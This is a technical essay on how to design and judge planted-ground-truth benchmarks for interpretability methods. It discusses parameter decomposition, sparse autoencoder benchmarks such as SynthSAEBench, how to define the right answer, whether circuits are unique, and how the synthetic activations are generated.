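*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. For each input, the method estimates how strongly each component affects the network's output, selects the top few and trains them to reproduce that output. A penalty keeps each component simple. Ideally, each component is one mechanism, such as the weights that store a single fact.

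The researchers tested the method on three small trained networks, starting with Elhage and colleagues' toy model. They took the correct answer there to be one component for each column of W. Nobody had built this answer into the network, so they had to argue for it on three grounds. The columns add up to W, an input needs only the columns of the features it contains, and each column is a very simple matrix. The method optimizes these same three properties, so the test can show whether the optimization reaches its target, but not whether the target is the right description of the network.

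Braun and colleagues argued that standard matrix decomposition methods could not succeed on this network even in principle, because they find at most two components when five features share two dimensions. They did not score any competing method on the network.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) then introduced a successor. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one components and trains a small function to predict which ones matter for a given input. The output must stay the same when the other components are shrunk by random amounts. The table compares the two methods on versions of the toy model. Direction match is the average cosine similarity between each column of W and its best-matching component. Length ratio is the component's size relative to the column's, so a value below 1 means the component is too small. Both are 1 for a perfect result.

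| Network | Earlier method: direction match | Earlier method: length ratio | Successor: direction match | Successor: length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with an extra layer | Did not find the mechanisms | – | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with an extra layer | Did not find the mechanisms | – | 1.000 | 1.031 |

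The successor was clearly better on these networks, but it was compared only with its inventors' previous method. Braun and colleagues had called that earlier method "very brittle" on the smallest network and had needed a special adjustment to make it work there. Bushnaq and colleagues add that it recovered the known mechanisms only when its settings were within a very narrow range. One setting is the expected number of active components, which a researcher would not usually know for a real network.

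The second toy network, called compressed computation, raised more basic problems. It must compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues reported that its output weights consist of about 100 components, one for each input. Bushnaq and colleagues used the successor method on the same kind of network and concluded that the output weights form a single mechanism. They were at first unsure which answer was right, but now think the earlier one came from a badly chosen setting, partly because the new decomposition reproduces the network's computations more cleanly.

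They may well be right, but a ground truth that changes with a method's output cannot independently check that method. The successor method also gives something like the old answer when one of its penalties is too strong. Bushnaq and colleagues have a reason to reject that setting, since it worsens the reconstruction, but the disagreement shows that the correct decomposition was never known for certain.

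*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* later questioned whether the network, which seems to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, works as its inventors thought. The network stores its inputs along random directions in 1,000 dimensions. These directions are not exactly at right angles, so the inputs mix slightly, and the training task rewards the network for dealing with this mixing. The paper separated the mixing from the intended task and found that the network's advantage over a simple solution that handles only 50 functions grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it.

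Braun and colleagues had already suspected that the network might not compute in superposition. One of them, Stefan Heimersheim, supervised the re-examination, so it was not fully independent. Success on this network is no longer good evidence that a method can separate computations in superposition, though the re-examination does not show that either decomposition of the weights is wrong.

By October 2026, researchers had applied parameter decomposition to a language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports a prediction loss of 2.71 for the original model and 2.84 for the decomposed version when its unimportant parts are randomly reduced. At that loss, by the paper's measure, the decomposed version captures about 27% of the original's performance. Because the language model has no known ground truth, the researchers tested how well the decomposition reproduces the model's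 behaviour. They call reproducing the behaviour a necessary but not sufficient condition for having found the real mechanisms.

### What a toy test can establish

A good result on a toy model shows that a method can work when its assumptions hold. It also helps check the code, since a program with a serious error is unlikely to recover 20 planted directions exactly. The test is most informative when the researchers make a precise prediction that could fail. Bushnaq and colleagues made such a prediction when they added an extra layer to the toy model with five features in two dimensions. Some methods split such a layer more and more finely as they are allowed more pieces. The researchers predicted that their method would stop at two pieces for the layer and five for the features, and it found exactly seven even though they had allowed many more.

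A toy model can also prove that a problem exists by producing one clear case. *A is for Absorption* used only four features to show that the sparsity penalty can make an SAE misrepresent a hierarchy, and later measurements on Gemma-2-2B suggest that the problem is common in practice. *Feature Hedging* (2025) similarly starts a Matryoshka SAE at the correct solution for four features and lets training move it away. This can show that the correct solution is unstable, but not whether the SAE would have found it from a random start. The paper's stated purpose is only to build intuition.

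These toy tests can't establish that a new method is generally better than its competitors, because they included between zero and three competitors and the new method's inventors chose the settings. They also can't show that a method works on other data. In the Matching Pursuit case, once overlapping features were allowed to occur together, a method could reconstruct the data well without recovering the true features.

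There appears to be no systematic study of authors' bias toward their own methods in interpretability, comparable to the one by Buchka and colleagues on methods for cleaning genetic data. The evidence for such a bias is therefore limited to analogy with other fields and single examples, which are mixed. Matching Pursuit did much worse when other researchers tested it, but Matryoshka SAEs did well on SynthSAEBench, and the comparisons between the two parameter-decomposition methods come from the methods' inventors. Even the Matching Pursuit result need not reflect bias, because an honest first test on data that happened to suit the method would produce the same gap.

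## Stating the aim and defining the right answer

The toy tests of Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs were a reasonable way to show that each design could work, but a poor way to rank it against others. Whether a benchmark is fair depends on its aim, so its builder should state the aim first and must then define the right answer, or estimand.

### Four aims

A planted benchmark can serve four aims:

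- Showing that a method can work. One generator that meets the method's assumptions is enough.
- Finding where a method breaks. The generator may be extreme or unrealistic.
- Ranking methods for users. The generators must resemble the data that users have, and the competitors must include the methods they would otherwise choose.
- Checking a performance measure. The competitors include artificial ones whose proper score the researcher knows beforehand, such as the oracle and the random SAEs in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

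Morris and colleagues consider simulations useful both for showing that a method can work and for pushing it until it fails. For rankings, they separate the question of how badly other methods fail when one method's assumptions are correct from the question of which method is most robust when all are wrong in some way. A benchmark in which every feature is a direction cannot show how robust SAEs are to features of other kinds.

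A study can have several aims if it addresses each one separately. *Utility-based optimization of Fujikawa's basket trial design* (Sauer, Ritz and Kieser, 2024) is a plan for tuning a type of clinical trial that tests one treatment in several groups of patients. It has a separate ADEMP plan for each of three questions: which search algorithm finds the best settings most quickly and reliably, how to define "best", and whether the resulting settings improve on those suggested earlier.

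### Which aims need neutral hands

*Phases of methodological research in biostatistics* (Heinze, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2023) divides research on statistical methods into four phases, like those used to test new drugs.

| Phase | What a study does | What readers know afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| I | Introduces an idea, with proofs or very simple examples | Whether the method is valid in theory |
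| II | Tries the method in a limited range of settings, with few competitors | Whether to use it cautiously, or not at all, in certain settings |
| III | Compares it with competitors in a wide range of settings | Where it is safe, and where it beats the alternatives |
| IV | Reviews the evidence and looks for unexpected failures | When to prefer it, when to avoid it and what can go wrong |

A method's inventors can carry out phases I and II, often in a single paper. For phase III, Heinze and colleagues want a neutral comparison if possible, and otherwise a statement of the authors' possible biases.

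One of their examples is Firth's correction, which David Firth derived in 1993 to reduce bias in regression estimates. In 2002, a simulation study showed that it improved on earlier ways of handling data for which ordinary logistic regression has no finite solution. In 2016, researchers who had not published work on the correction tested it in 465 scenarios. In 2018, another team summarized the evidence and explained why different remedies for the problem give different results. Few methods have such a complete record. Heinze and colleagues sorted articles from four biostatistics journals into phases and found only a few in phase IV, though this was a small pilot with one rater per journal.

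Under this scheme, researchers who propose a new interpretability method can fairly use planted data to show that it works when its assumptions hold. They can also report where it fails, and readers have little reason to suspect bias in such a report. A ranking of methods should come from people with no stake in the result. SynthSAEBench comes close, since neither of its authors invented any of the five designs it compares. However, both had co-written *Feature Hedging*, which proposed an improved Matryoshka SAE, and the Matryoshka design recovered the features best. Readers of a ranking should know about such links, even though they don't prove bias.

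The phases do not cover checking a measure. The people with a stake in that check are those who proposed the measure and those whose methods score well on it.

### Is a planted benchmark a lower bound?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test, reasoning that a design good enough for a real language model should also work on artificial data that satisfy the design's main assumption. A design that fails on the artificial data should therefore fail on the real model too.

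This conclusion follows only if the artificial data are no harder than real activations in any other respect. Otherwise, the extra difficulty may have caused the failure.

SynthSAEBench may also differ from a real model in how much its features overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would need about a billion features to have as much overlap as the benchmark. Nobody knows how many features the real model has. If it has far fewer, its features may overlap less, and the benchmark may be harder than the real task. This matters at least for Matching Pursuit SAEs, which recovered features less well as overlap grew.

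The directions in real models may also be arranged differently from SynthSAEBench's random ones. If parent and child directions are closer to right angles in real models, Matching Pursuit's poor result on SynthSAEBench is weak evidence about real models. Its poor scores on Gemma-2-2B are separate evidence, however.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they do not know how to set the number of features, their overlap, their correlations or the depth of the hierarchy. They also warn of "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that nobody has thought to include. These gaps limit what we can conclude from a method's failure in simulation as well as from its success.

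The researchers do have evidence that the task is possible. They trained logistic regression classifiers on the artificial activations with the true labels, and these reached an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. F1 combines missed detections and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The activations therefore contain information that the SAEs failed to extract. But the classifiers had labels and covered only the 4,096 most frequent features, so their success does not show that the task is as easy as the real one without labels.

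Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also conclude that the bottleneck is in the SAEs and their training, not in the linear representation hypothesis. Their results show that SAEs can fail when the hypothesis holds, but cannot rule out that departures from it cause additional failures in real models.

A researcher who wants a lower bound should make the data easy in every respect except the one under test, or show that the failure persists as each setting becomes easier. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso partly did this by varying the correlations, frequencies, strengths and hierarchy. The Matryoshka SAE generally recovered features best. But when the strengths varied a lot, the standard SAE matched the planted directions best, so even the ranking depended somewhat on a setting that nobody can determine from a real model.

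Statisticians have the same difficulty with methods for meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. *Using Monte Carlo experiments to select meta‐analytic estimators* quotes an earlier assessment that there is "no way of determining which conditions actually underlie real-world data", although many simulation studies had recommended a single method. The paper therefore tested 11 methods on the generators of four earlier studies instead of choosing one.

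Passing a lower-bound test is a poor basis for recommending a method. A method that recovers every planted direction may still fail on features that are not directions, such as the circle formed by weekdays in some language models. Making the data easier also makes a success less informative, even though it makes a failure more informative.

### Direction, activity, causal effect or circuit

Morris and colleagues reviewed published simulation studies and found 64 that set out to estimate a quantity, of which 51 stated what the quantity was. If researchers do not specify this quantity, called the estimand, two correct methods can seem to contradict each other.

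Their example is a clinical trial with a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose half the patients are severely ill and half mildly ill. Among the severely ill, 20% recover without treatment and 50% with it. Among the mildly ill, 50% recover without treatment and 80% with it. In both groups, the odds of recovery (recoveries divided by non-recoveries) are four times as high with treatment. But in the trial as a whole, 35% recover without treatment and 65% with it, so the odds are only about 3.4 times as high. An analysis that accounts for severity estimates 4, and one that ignores it estimates 3.4. Both are right, but Morris and colleagues warn that a researcher who overlooks the difference may conclude that one of them is biased.

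Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake with at least four estimands: a feature's direction, its activity, its causal effect, and a circuit.

A feature's activity is the set of inputs on which it is present and its strength on each. An SAE can get a feature's direction right and its activity wrong. Under absorption, for example, a latent can have exactly the right direction but fail to activate when a more specific latent does. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strengths of features more variable, every SAE design matched the planted directions better but detected the features less accurately. They explain that variation makes the directions easier to pick out, while weak activations are hard to distinguish from the overlap of other features. Whether variable strengths help or harm an SAE therefore depends on whether the estimand is direction or activity.

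The causal effect of a component depends on how the researcher intervenes. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model answering two-option questions about capital cities. Setting the neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model needed the neurons to be active, but there was no sign that they carried information about the particular city. A method should therefore find these neurons if it looks for components the model needs, but not if it looks for components that distinguish one question from another.

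For a circuit, the researcher must choose whether to define the right answer by its components or by the connections between them. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, scored the same circuits both ways. They first kept only the connections that the search had selected, then kept every connection leaving any component from which the search had selected at least one. Keeping the additional connections raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

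The size of the components matters too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) extracted circuits of large components and circuits of individual neurons. The large components recurred across examples of a task, but removing one task's circuit damaged an unrelated task about as much as removing that task's own circuit did. The neuron circuits were specific to their task, but few of their neurons recurred across examples.

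The definition of a circuit must also specify the inputs it applies to. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found circuits for different variants of the same task and tested each on the other variants. Both circuits worked on both variants in only 43 of 136 pairs of variants. A benchmark that plants a circuit for one kind of input should therefore test methods on that kind of input. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) defines the target as each component's importance across a whole population of inputs. It adds that the reported circuit also depends on how the researcher selects components, including settings such as the threshold for keeping one.

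The generator limits which estimands a benchmark can use. Synthetic activations have planted directions and activity, but they don't feed into a network, so they cannot test whether a method finds causal effects or circuits.

### Answers that count as the same

Some differences between a method's output and the planted answer are not errors. Latents have no natural order, so a scorer must first match them with features. The scale of a direction is also arbitrary, because doubling its length and halving the feature's strength gives the same activation. Researchers therefore often fix every direction at length 1.

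*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the planted directions are an optimal solution for an SAE when the features are extremely rare, their directions do not overlap positively, and the SAE has enough latents. The result holds only up to reordering the latents and adding unused ones.

A latent in an ordinary SAE cannot be negative, so it cannot represent a feature that points in the opposite direction. But SynthSAEBench's direction measure ignores the sign and would give a reversed latent full credit.

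Sometimes a generator has more than one correct description. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) defines a task in which groups of earlier positions in a sequence each contribute to the next item. Reordering the groups changes nothing, but overlapping groups with different weights can also produce exactly the same data. In the paper's experiments, the networks consistently learned the version with separate groups, so the planted description was a sensible answer key for them, even though other descriptions fit the data equally well.

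How a benchmark should score split features depends on its aim. Suppose one latent fires for dogs in questions and another for dogs in all other sentences. Together they detect every mention of a dog, but each misses some. If the scorer allows only one latent per feature, it will count one of them as a poor detector and the other as surplus. That is fair if users want one latent per concept, but not if the aim is only to test whether the SAE captures the information. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* uses a specific task to compare SAEs with a dictionary of features that the researchers compute from concepts they already know to be relevant. It does not require an exact match, so an SAE can do well with a different representation if that representation is similarly useful.

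### When several answers are right

An estimand is identifiable if the available evidence is consistent with only one answer, apart from harmless differences such as order. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) argues that claiming to learn the true features from data is "vacuous" until someone has shown that the data determine them.

Planting the answer does not guarantee this. In the earlier example of two features that share one number, a reading of 0 is ambiguous even to someone who knows both directions. More generally, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that recovering a feature's activity from noisy data requires the directions to meet conditions such as low overlap. It adds that researchers know little about whether the directions SAEs learn meet these conditions.

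For circuits, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested identifiability by brute force, to see whether the usual criteria would pick out a single account of how a network computes a function. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in many ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

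They first searched for circuits. They ran every possible subset of the network's neurons and connections as a network of its own, and kept the 85 that reproduced the full network's output perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed every way of reading its neurons as logic gates that agreed with the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 readings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms. For each, they looked for neurons that could stand for its intermediate steps. Neurons qualified if changing them had the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change to a step in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

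In further experiments on networks trained to compute various logic gates, the number of explanations rose steeply with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm match. Training a network on more gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

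These networks are far smaller than language models, and the counts include near-duplicates, since a perfect circuit with one harmless extra connection is counted separately. But Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one candidate. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

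*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in the language model GPT-2. Chen and colleagues found one circuit for the name-completion task of Wang and colleagues, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both. Each circuit produced the right name every time with the rest of the network switched off. Chen and colleagues therefore object that benchmarks such as InterpBench assume a single correct circuit.

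Part of this variety comes from a lenient criterion, since a circuit only had to prefer the right name to the wrong one. Chen and colleagues also ran another search method with two goals, and found that a stricter definition of the right answer narrowed the range of circuits but did not reduce it to one. The least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 6% when circuits only had to get the task right, and 34% when they had to reproduce the model's full output probabilities.

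Makou and colleagues found more overlap between circuits than Chen and colleagues did, but they did not try to make the circuits differ. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a copying task, using words of different frequencies. The circuits differed in structure, but in all except the smallest model, the connections shared across most frequency groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

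A planted circuit is therefore a correct answer but not necessarily the only one, and a benchmark could penalize a method for finding another. The builder can look for other circuits beforehand, for example by running the search of Chen and colleagues with a penalty for reusing the planted connections. If another circuit works equally well, the builder can change the network, accept both answers, or define the estimand more strictly. Makou and colleagues checked their procedure on small networks trained to follow two different rules. Before searching for circuits, they removed components directly to confirm that the rules relied on different parts of the network.

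Whether the answer must be unique also depends on the aim. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so. A benchmark for that purpose should score prediction or control rather than agreement with the planted circuit.

### A dictionary with too few latents

An SAE with fewer latents than there are features cannot give each feature its own latent. *Feature Hedging* shows that such an SAE may mix features in one latent, so a benchmark must specify whether a mixture is an error.

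The simplest case has one latent and two features of strength 1, with directions d₁ and d₂ at right angles. Feature 1 occurs alone on 30% of inputs, both features occur together on 10%, and feature 2 never occurs alone. The SAE uses the same direction for encoding and decoding:

w = cos θ · d₁ + sin θ · d₂.

At θ = 0, the latent represents feature 1 alone. The squared reconstruction error is sin²θ when only feature 1 is present and 1 − sin 2θ when both are, so the average error is

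0.3 sin²θ + 0.1 (1 − sin 2θ).

A pure latent for feature 1 has an average reconstruction error of 0.100. The lowest error is about 0.070, at an angle of 17°, where w is roughly 0.96 d₁ + 0.29 d₂. Minimizing reconstruction error therefore favors this mixture over the pure latent. In the paper, adding a sparsity penalty did not move the minimum.

This latent is perfect when judged by activity, because it fires exactly when feature 1 is present. When judged by direction, it passes with a threshold of 0.9 but fails with one of 0.99, because its cosine similarity to feature 1 is 0.96. Swapping the two frequencies, so that the features usually occur together, lowers the similarity to 0.76, but the latent still detects feature 1 perfectly.

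Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count mixtures as errors. They recommend 4,096 latents for SynthSAEBench's 16,384 features because they expect SAEs on real language models always to have too few latents. They see mixing as a problem for SAE designers to solve, not a flaw in the test. Evidence from Gemma-2-2B suggests that the shortage of latents is realistic. *Feature Hedging* trained SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents, then added 64 more to each and continued training. At every width, the old latents shifted along the new latents' directions by more than chance would explain, as expected if they had contained parts of other features. The effect was much smaller in wide SAEs.

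An SAE with fewer latents than features can minimize its reconstruction error and still get a low score, so the score reflects the shortage of latents as well as the quality of the design. A second condition with as many latents as features helps separate these two effects. In *Feature Hedging*, a single latent could mix two correlated features, but an SAE with two latents learned both correctly.

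A researcher could instead accept the mixture as the best reconstruction possible with one latent. This makes sense for testing whether training reaches its objective, but a perfect score would no longer mean that each latent stands for one feature.

The researcher should choose which errors to penalize before seeing any results, because this choice can decide which design wins. *Feature Hedging* argues that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase mixing, because their early latents act like a very narrow SAE. Penalizing only absorption would therefore favour Matryoshka SAEs over standard ones, and penalizing only mixing would do the opposite.

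The plan should also specify which features a narrow SAE ought to find. SynthSAEBench's direction measure pairs each latent with a different feature and averages the similarity over the pairs, so an SAE with 4,096 latents can score equally well by matching any 4,096 of the 16,384 features. If common features matter more to users than rare ones, the estimand should be how well the SAE recovers the common features.

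## Generating activations with planted features

After stating the aim and the estimand, a benchmark builder has to choose a generator. SynthSAEBench is a useful one to study because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso published its settings and code, so anyone can change a setting and see which methods benefit.

### The recipe

Suppose there are N features and D dimensions. The generator draws the directions once (step 1) and then repeats steps 2 to 5 for every activation.

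1. For each feature i, draw D numbers from a normal distribution and divide the resulting vector by its length. This gives a random direction dᵢ of length 1. A short optimization then pushes overlapping directions slightly apart.
2. Decide which features are on. Draw a number gᵢ for each feature from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is on if gᵢ exceeds a threshold that a normal draw passes with probability pᵢ. For a feature with a 5% chance, the threshold is 1.64.
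3. Give each active feature a strength cᵢ = ReLU(μᵢ + σᵢξᵢ), where ξᵢ is another normal draw, μᵢ is the feature's typical strength and σᵢ sets how much the strength varies.
4. Apply the tree rules. A child feature goes off if its parent is off. If several children of one parent are on, a random one stays on and the others go off. The generator then multiplies the child's strength by c_parent / μ_parent, so a strong "dog" comes with a strong "poodle".
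5. Add up the active features and a fixed offset: a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b.

To make features co-occur, the generator correlates the draws in step 2:

gᵢ = Σₖ Fᵢₖεₖ + √δᵢ ηᵢ.

All features share the 25 random numbers εₖ, and each feature i also has its own ηᵢ. Two features with similar weights Fᵢₖ tend to be on together. The weights are random, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and δᵢ keeps the variance of gᵢ at 1.

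The tree rules turn some children off, which would make them rarer than intended. The generator therefore raises a child's chance in step 2 from pᵢ to

(pᵢ / p_parent) × (1 + Σ p_sibling / p_parent).

This correction is approximate and sometimes cannot work. If a parent is on for 10% of inputs, four mutually exclusive children cannot each be on for 4%, because together they would need 16%. The toolkit's manual, Decode Research's *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, warns of this problem. A builder should therefore report the intended frequencies and also measure the actual ones in the generated data.

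### One activation by hand

In an example with four features in two dimensions, "dog" is on for 30% of inputs and has two mutually exclusive children, "poodle" and "retriever", each with a target frequency of 6%. The corrected chance for each child is therefore 0.06/0.30 × (1 + 0.06/0.30) = 24%. If the draws are independent, each child ends up on for about 6.3% of inputs.

| Feature | Direction | Chance in step 2 | Threshold | Draw | Strength after the tree rules |
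|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | 30% | 0.52 | 0.9, on | 6 |
| Poodle | (0, 1) | 24% | 0.71 | 1.1, on | 4 × 6/5 = 4.8 |
| Retriever | (0.6, −0.8) | 24% | 0.71 | 0.8, on | 0, because poodle won the random choice |
| Outdoors | (0.8, 0.6) | 10% | 1.28 | 1.5, on | 5 |

The poodle's strength was 4 before scaling. "Dog" has a typical strength of 5 but came out at 6, which raises the poodle's strength by a fifth. With an offset of (1, −1), the activation is

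6 × (1, 0) + 4.8 × (0, 1) + 5 × (0.8, 0.6) + (1, −1) = (11, 6.8).

An SAE receives only the two numbers 11 and 6.8. The answer key contains the four directions and the strengths 6, 4.8, 0 and 5.

### The standard settings and the methods they help

The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 trees of 85 features each (one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren), and the other 5,504 are outside the trees. On average, about 34 features are on in a sample. This number, the L0, results from the other settings; the builders did not set it directly.

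Typical strengths run from 5 for the most common feature to 4 for the rarest, and the offset has length 10. If the active features were at right angles, an activation would be about √(34 × 4.5² + 10²) ≈ 28 long. The actual average is also 28, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare with layer 10 of Pythia-160m, a small open language model with 768 dimensions.

| Setting | Standard choice | Methods it helps |
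|---|---|---|
| Shape of features | Every feature is a direction | All methods that look for directions, including SAEs |
| Correlations outside the tree rules | Weak and random | Methods that tend to merge features that occur together |
| Hierarchy | 128 trees with exclusive siblings | Matryoshka SAEs, which counteract absorption |
| Frequencies | From 40% down to 0.05%, following a power law (Zipf's law) | Methods that learn common features first; equal frequencies would remove this advantage |
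| L0 | Known to the researcher | Methods that need the right L0 to work well |
| Width of the SAE | 4,096 latents | Methods that give priority to common features; 16,384 latents would leave room for all |

The choice of directions may also favour some SAEs over others. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that each SAE design's encoder implies an assumption about how concepts lie in the data, and that the SAE works well only if the data match that assumption. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts SAEs with methods that treat concepts as points rather than directions and reconstruct each activation as a weighted average of a few of these points. SynthSAEBench has no condition designed for such methods.

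The hierarchy and the frequencies together help Matryoshka SAEs. Matryoshka training encourages the early latents to learn common, general features, and the generator always makes the more general features more common. It assigns features to the trees level by level, starting with the most common, so the 128 roots have the highest intended frequencies and the features outside the trees have the lowest. The 4,096 features with the highest intended frequencies therefore all belong to trees. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* assumes that an SAE of the standard width will learn roughly these features.

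The sizes also nearly match. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained the first 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents of their Matryoshka SAEs to reconstruct the activation, and the top three levels of the trees contain 128, 512 and 2,048 features. The match is not exact, because the latent counts are cumulative and the level sizes are not. It may also be a coincidence, since repeated factors of four are a natural choice. But someone training an SAE on a real model would not know the level sizes.

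The choice of L0 also affects the comparison. Among the 4,096 most common features, about 25 are on in an average sample. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report results at L0 values of both 25 and 20, because some designs do better at 20. When L0 falls from 25 to 20, the F1 score of BatchTopK rises from 0.73 to 0.82, while that of the Matryoshka SAE falls from 0.88 to 0.86. Testing only at the "correct" L0 of 25 would show a gap of 0.15 between them, compared with 0.04 at 20. Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real model, so a fair test would also include incorrect values.

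The width limits the best possible score. The discussion of *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, a post by one of the benchmark's authors, includes his result from training a decoder with 4,096 latents on the true feature strengths. The decoder's directions reached an average similarity of only about 0.87 with the planted ones, so a score of 0.84 on this measure is much closer to the practical limit than it looks.

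### How crowded the directions are

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. Their cosine similarity averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√D in D dimensions, or 0.036 when D = 768. But each feature has 16,383 others, and the closest of them overlaps with it much more than a typical one does.

A simple argument gives the size of this largest overlap. For large D, the similarity roughly follows a normal distribution, so the chance that one other feature overlaps by more than t is roughly e^(−Dt²/2), ignoring a factor that changes slowly with t. The expected number of features that overlap by more than t is then N e^(−Dt²/2). The largest overlap lies near the point where this number falls to 1:

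N e^(−Dt²/2) = 1, which gives t = √(2 ln N / D).

For SynthSAEBench, ln 16,384 is 9.70, so t = √(19.4/768) ≈ 0.16. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report an average of about 0.15. The formula's result is slightly too high because it ignores the slowly changing factor, and the optimization in step 1 also reduces the overlap a little. *How much superposition is there*, a post on the benchmark's design, gives 0.14.

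N appears only inside a logarithm, so adding features increases the largest overlap very slowly. A million features in 768 dimensions would raise the estimate only to 0.19. Ten trillion features in 8,192 dimensions, the width of some large open models, would have an estimated overlap of 0.09. A benchmark can therefore reproduce the crowding of a much larger model with relatively few features, as long as it also uses few dimensions. Using fewer features also speeds up generation, from about 7,000 samples per second with a million features to about 300,000 with 16,384.

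Many small overlaps also add up. With 34 active features of strength 4.5, the random signal along an absent feature's direction is roughly √34 × 4.5 × 0.036 ≈ 0.95. Most planted features have a strength of 4 to 5 when active, well above this signal, but weak ones can be hard to distinguish from it.

All these calculations assume random directions. Scherlis objects that in the directions SAEs find in real models, similar features have similar directions, and the overlaps carry meaning. Two models can have the same average largest overlap even if unrelated features overlap in one and related features overlap in the other. These could be very different problems for an SAE, because related features are also more likely to occur together.

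### What happens when the settings change

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran ablations, changing one setting at a time to test how much their results depend on it. The table leaves out two ablations discussed earlier, on the number of dimensions and the variability of strengths.

| What they changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Strength of the correlations | Detection of features became slightly worse as correlations grew; the effect on directions was mixed |
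| Number of shared random numbers behind the correlations, from 1 to 100 | Almost no effect |
| Frequencies of all features, scaled down together | Broadly the same pattern: Matryoshka SAEs best at recovering features, Matching Pursuit SAEs best at reconstruction |
| Trees with 2 children per feature and 6 levels below the root | The same general pattern |

The Matryoshka SAEs also lead on the deeper trees, so their lead does not depend on levels that grow by a factor of four. The results on correlations are harder to interpret because the correlations were weak. At the standard settings, the correlation between the draws for two features has a standard deviation of 0.1² × √25 = 0.05. If two features are each on for 1% of inputs, a correlation of 0.05 makes them occur together on 0.014% of inputs instead of 0.010%. The tree rules have a much larger effect. If a child is on for 1% of inputs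 and its parent is on for 10%, the two occur together ten times as often as they would by chance.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suspect that the hierarchy and the overlap between directions have a larger effect than the correlations. Their results do not show that strong correlations are harmless. An example in Decode Research's manual uses correlations of 0.3 to 0.8 for a small model.

None of the published ablations removes the trees, makes all features equally common, gives the SAE as many latents as there are features, or adds features that are not directions. The first two changes would be most useful for judging whether the generator favours Matryoshka SAEs. The toolkit supports both, so another team could test them without writing a new generator.

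### Is the generator realistic?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SynthSAEBench is a reasonable stand-in for a language model because SAEs behave similarly on both. They report at least five similarities:

- Matryoshka SAEs do well on measures of feature quality despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct activations well but do badly on those measures.
- Classifiers trained with labels detect features better than SAEs do.
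- Raising L0 makes latents miss fewer occurrences of a feature but give more false alarms.
- With the usual settings, JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent has its own activation threshold, end up with similar numbers of latents that never activate.

The first two similarities are the strongest evidence because they are specific. Of two designs, one reconstructs better and the other has better features, on both artificial and real activations. The classifier results and the effect of L0 are weaker evidence. A classifier with labels would probably beat a method without them on many kinds of data, and almost any detector that fires more often will miss less and give more false alarms.

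Researchers had observed the main patterns in language models before the benchmark existed. According to the post on autonomous research, the benchmark's designers deliberately made it difficult by including known challenges for SAEs, such as hierarchy. There is no sign that they adjusted the settings until the patterns appeared, but reproducing a known result is weaker evidence than predicting a new one.

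Korznikov and colleagues used a different generator from SynthSAEBench's and also found SAEs that reconstructed activations well without recovering most of the features. Reproducing that pattern therefore doesn't show that the particular trees, frequencies and correlations in SynthSAEBench are right. To show this, researchers would have to find a pattern that appears on both real models and SynthSAEBench but disappears when they replace one of these parts with a plausible alternative.

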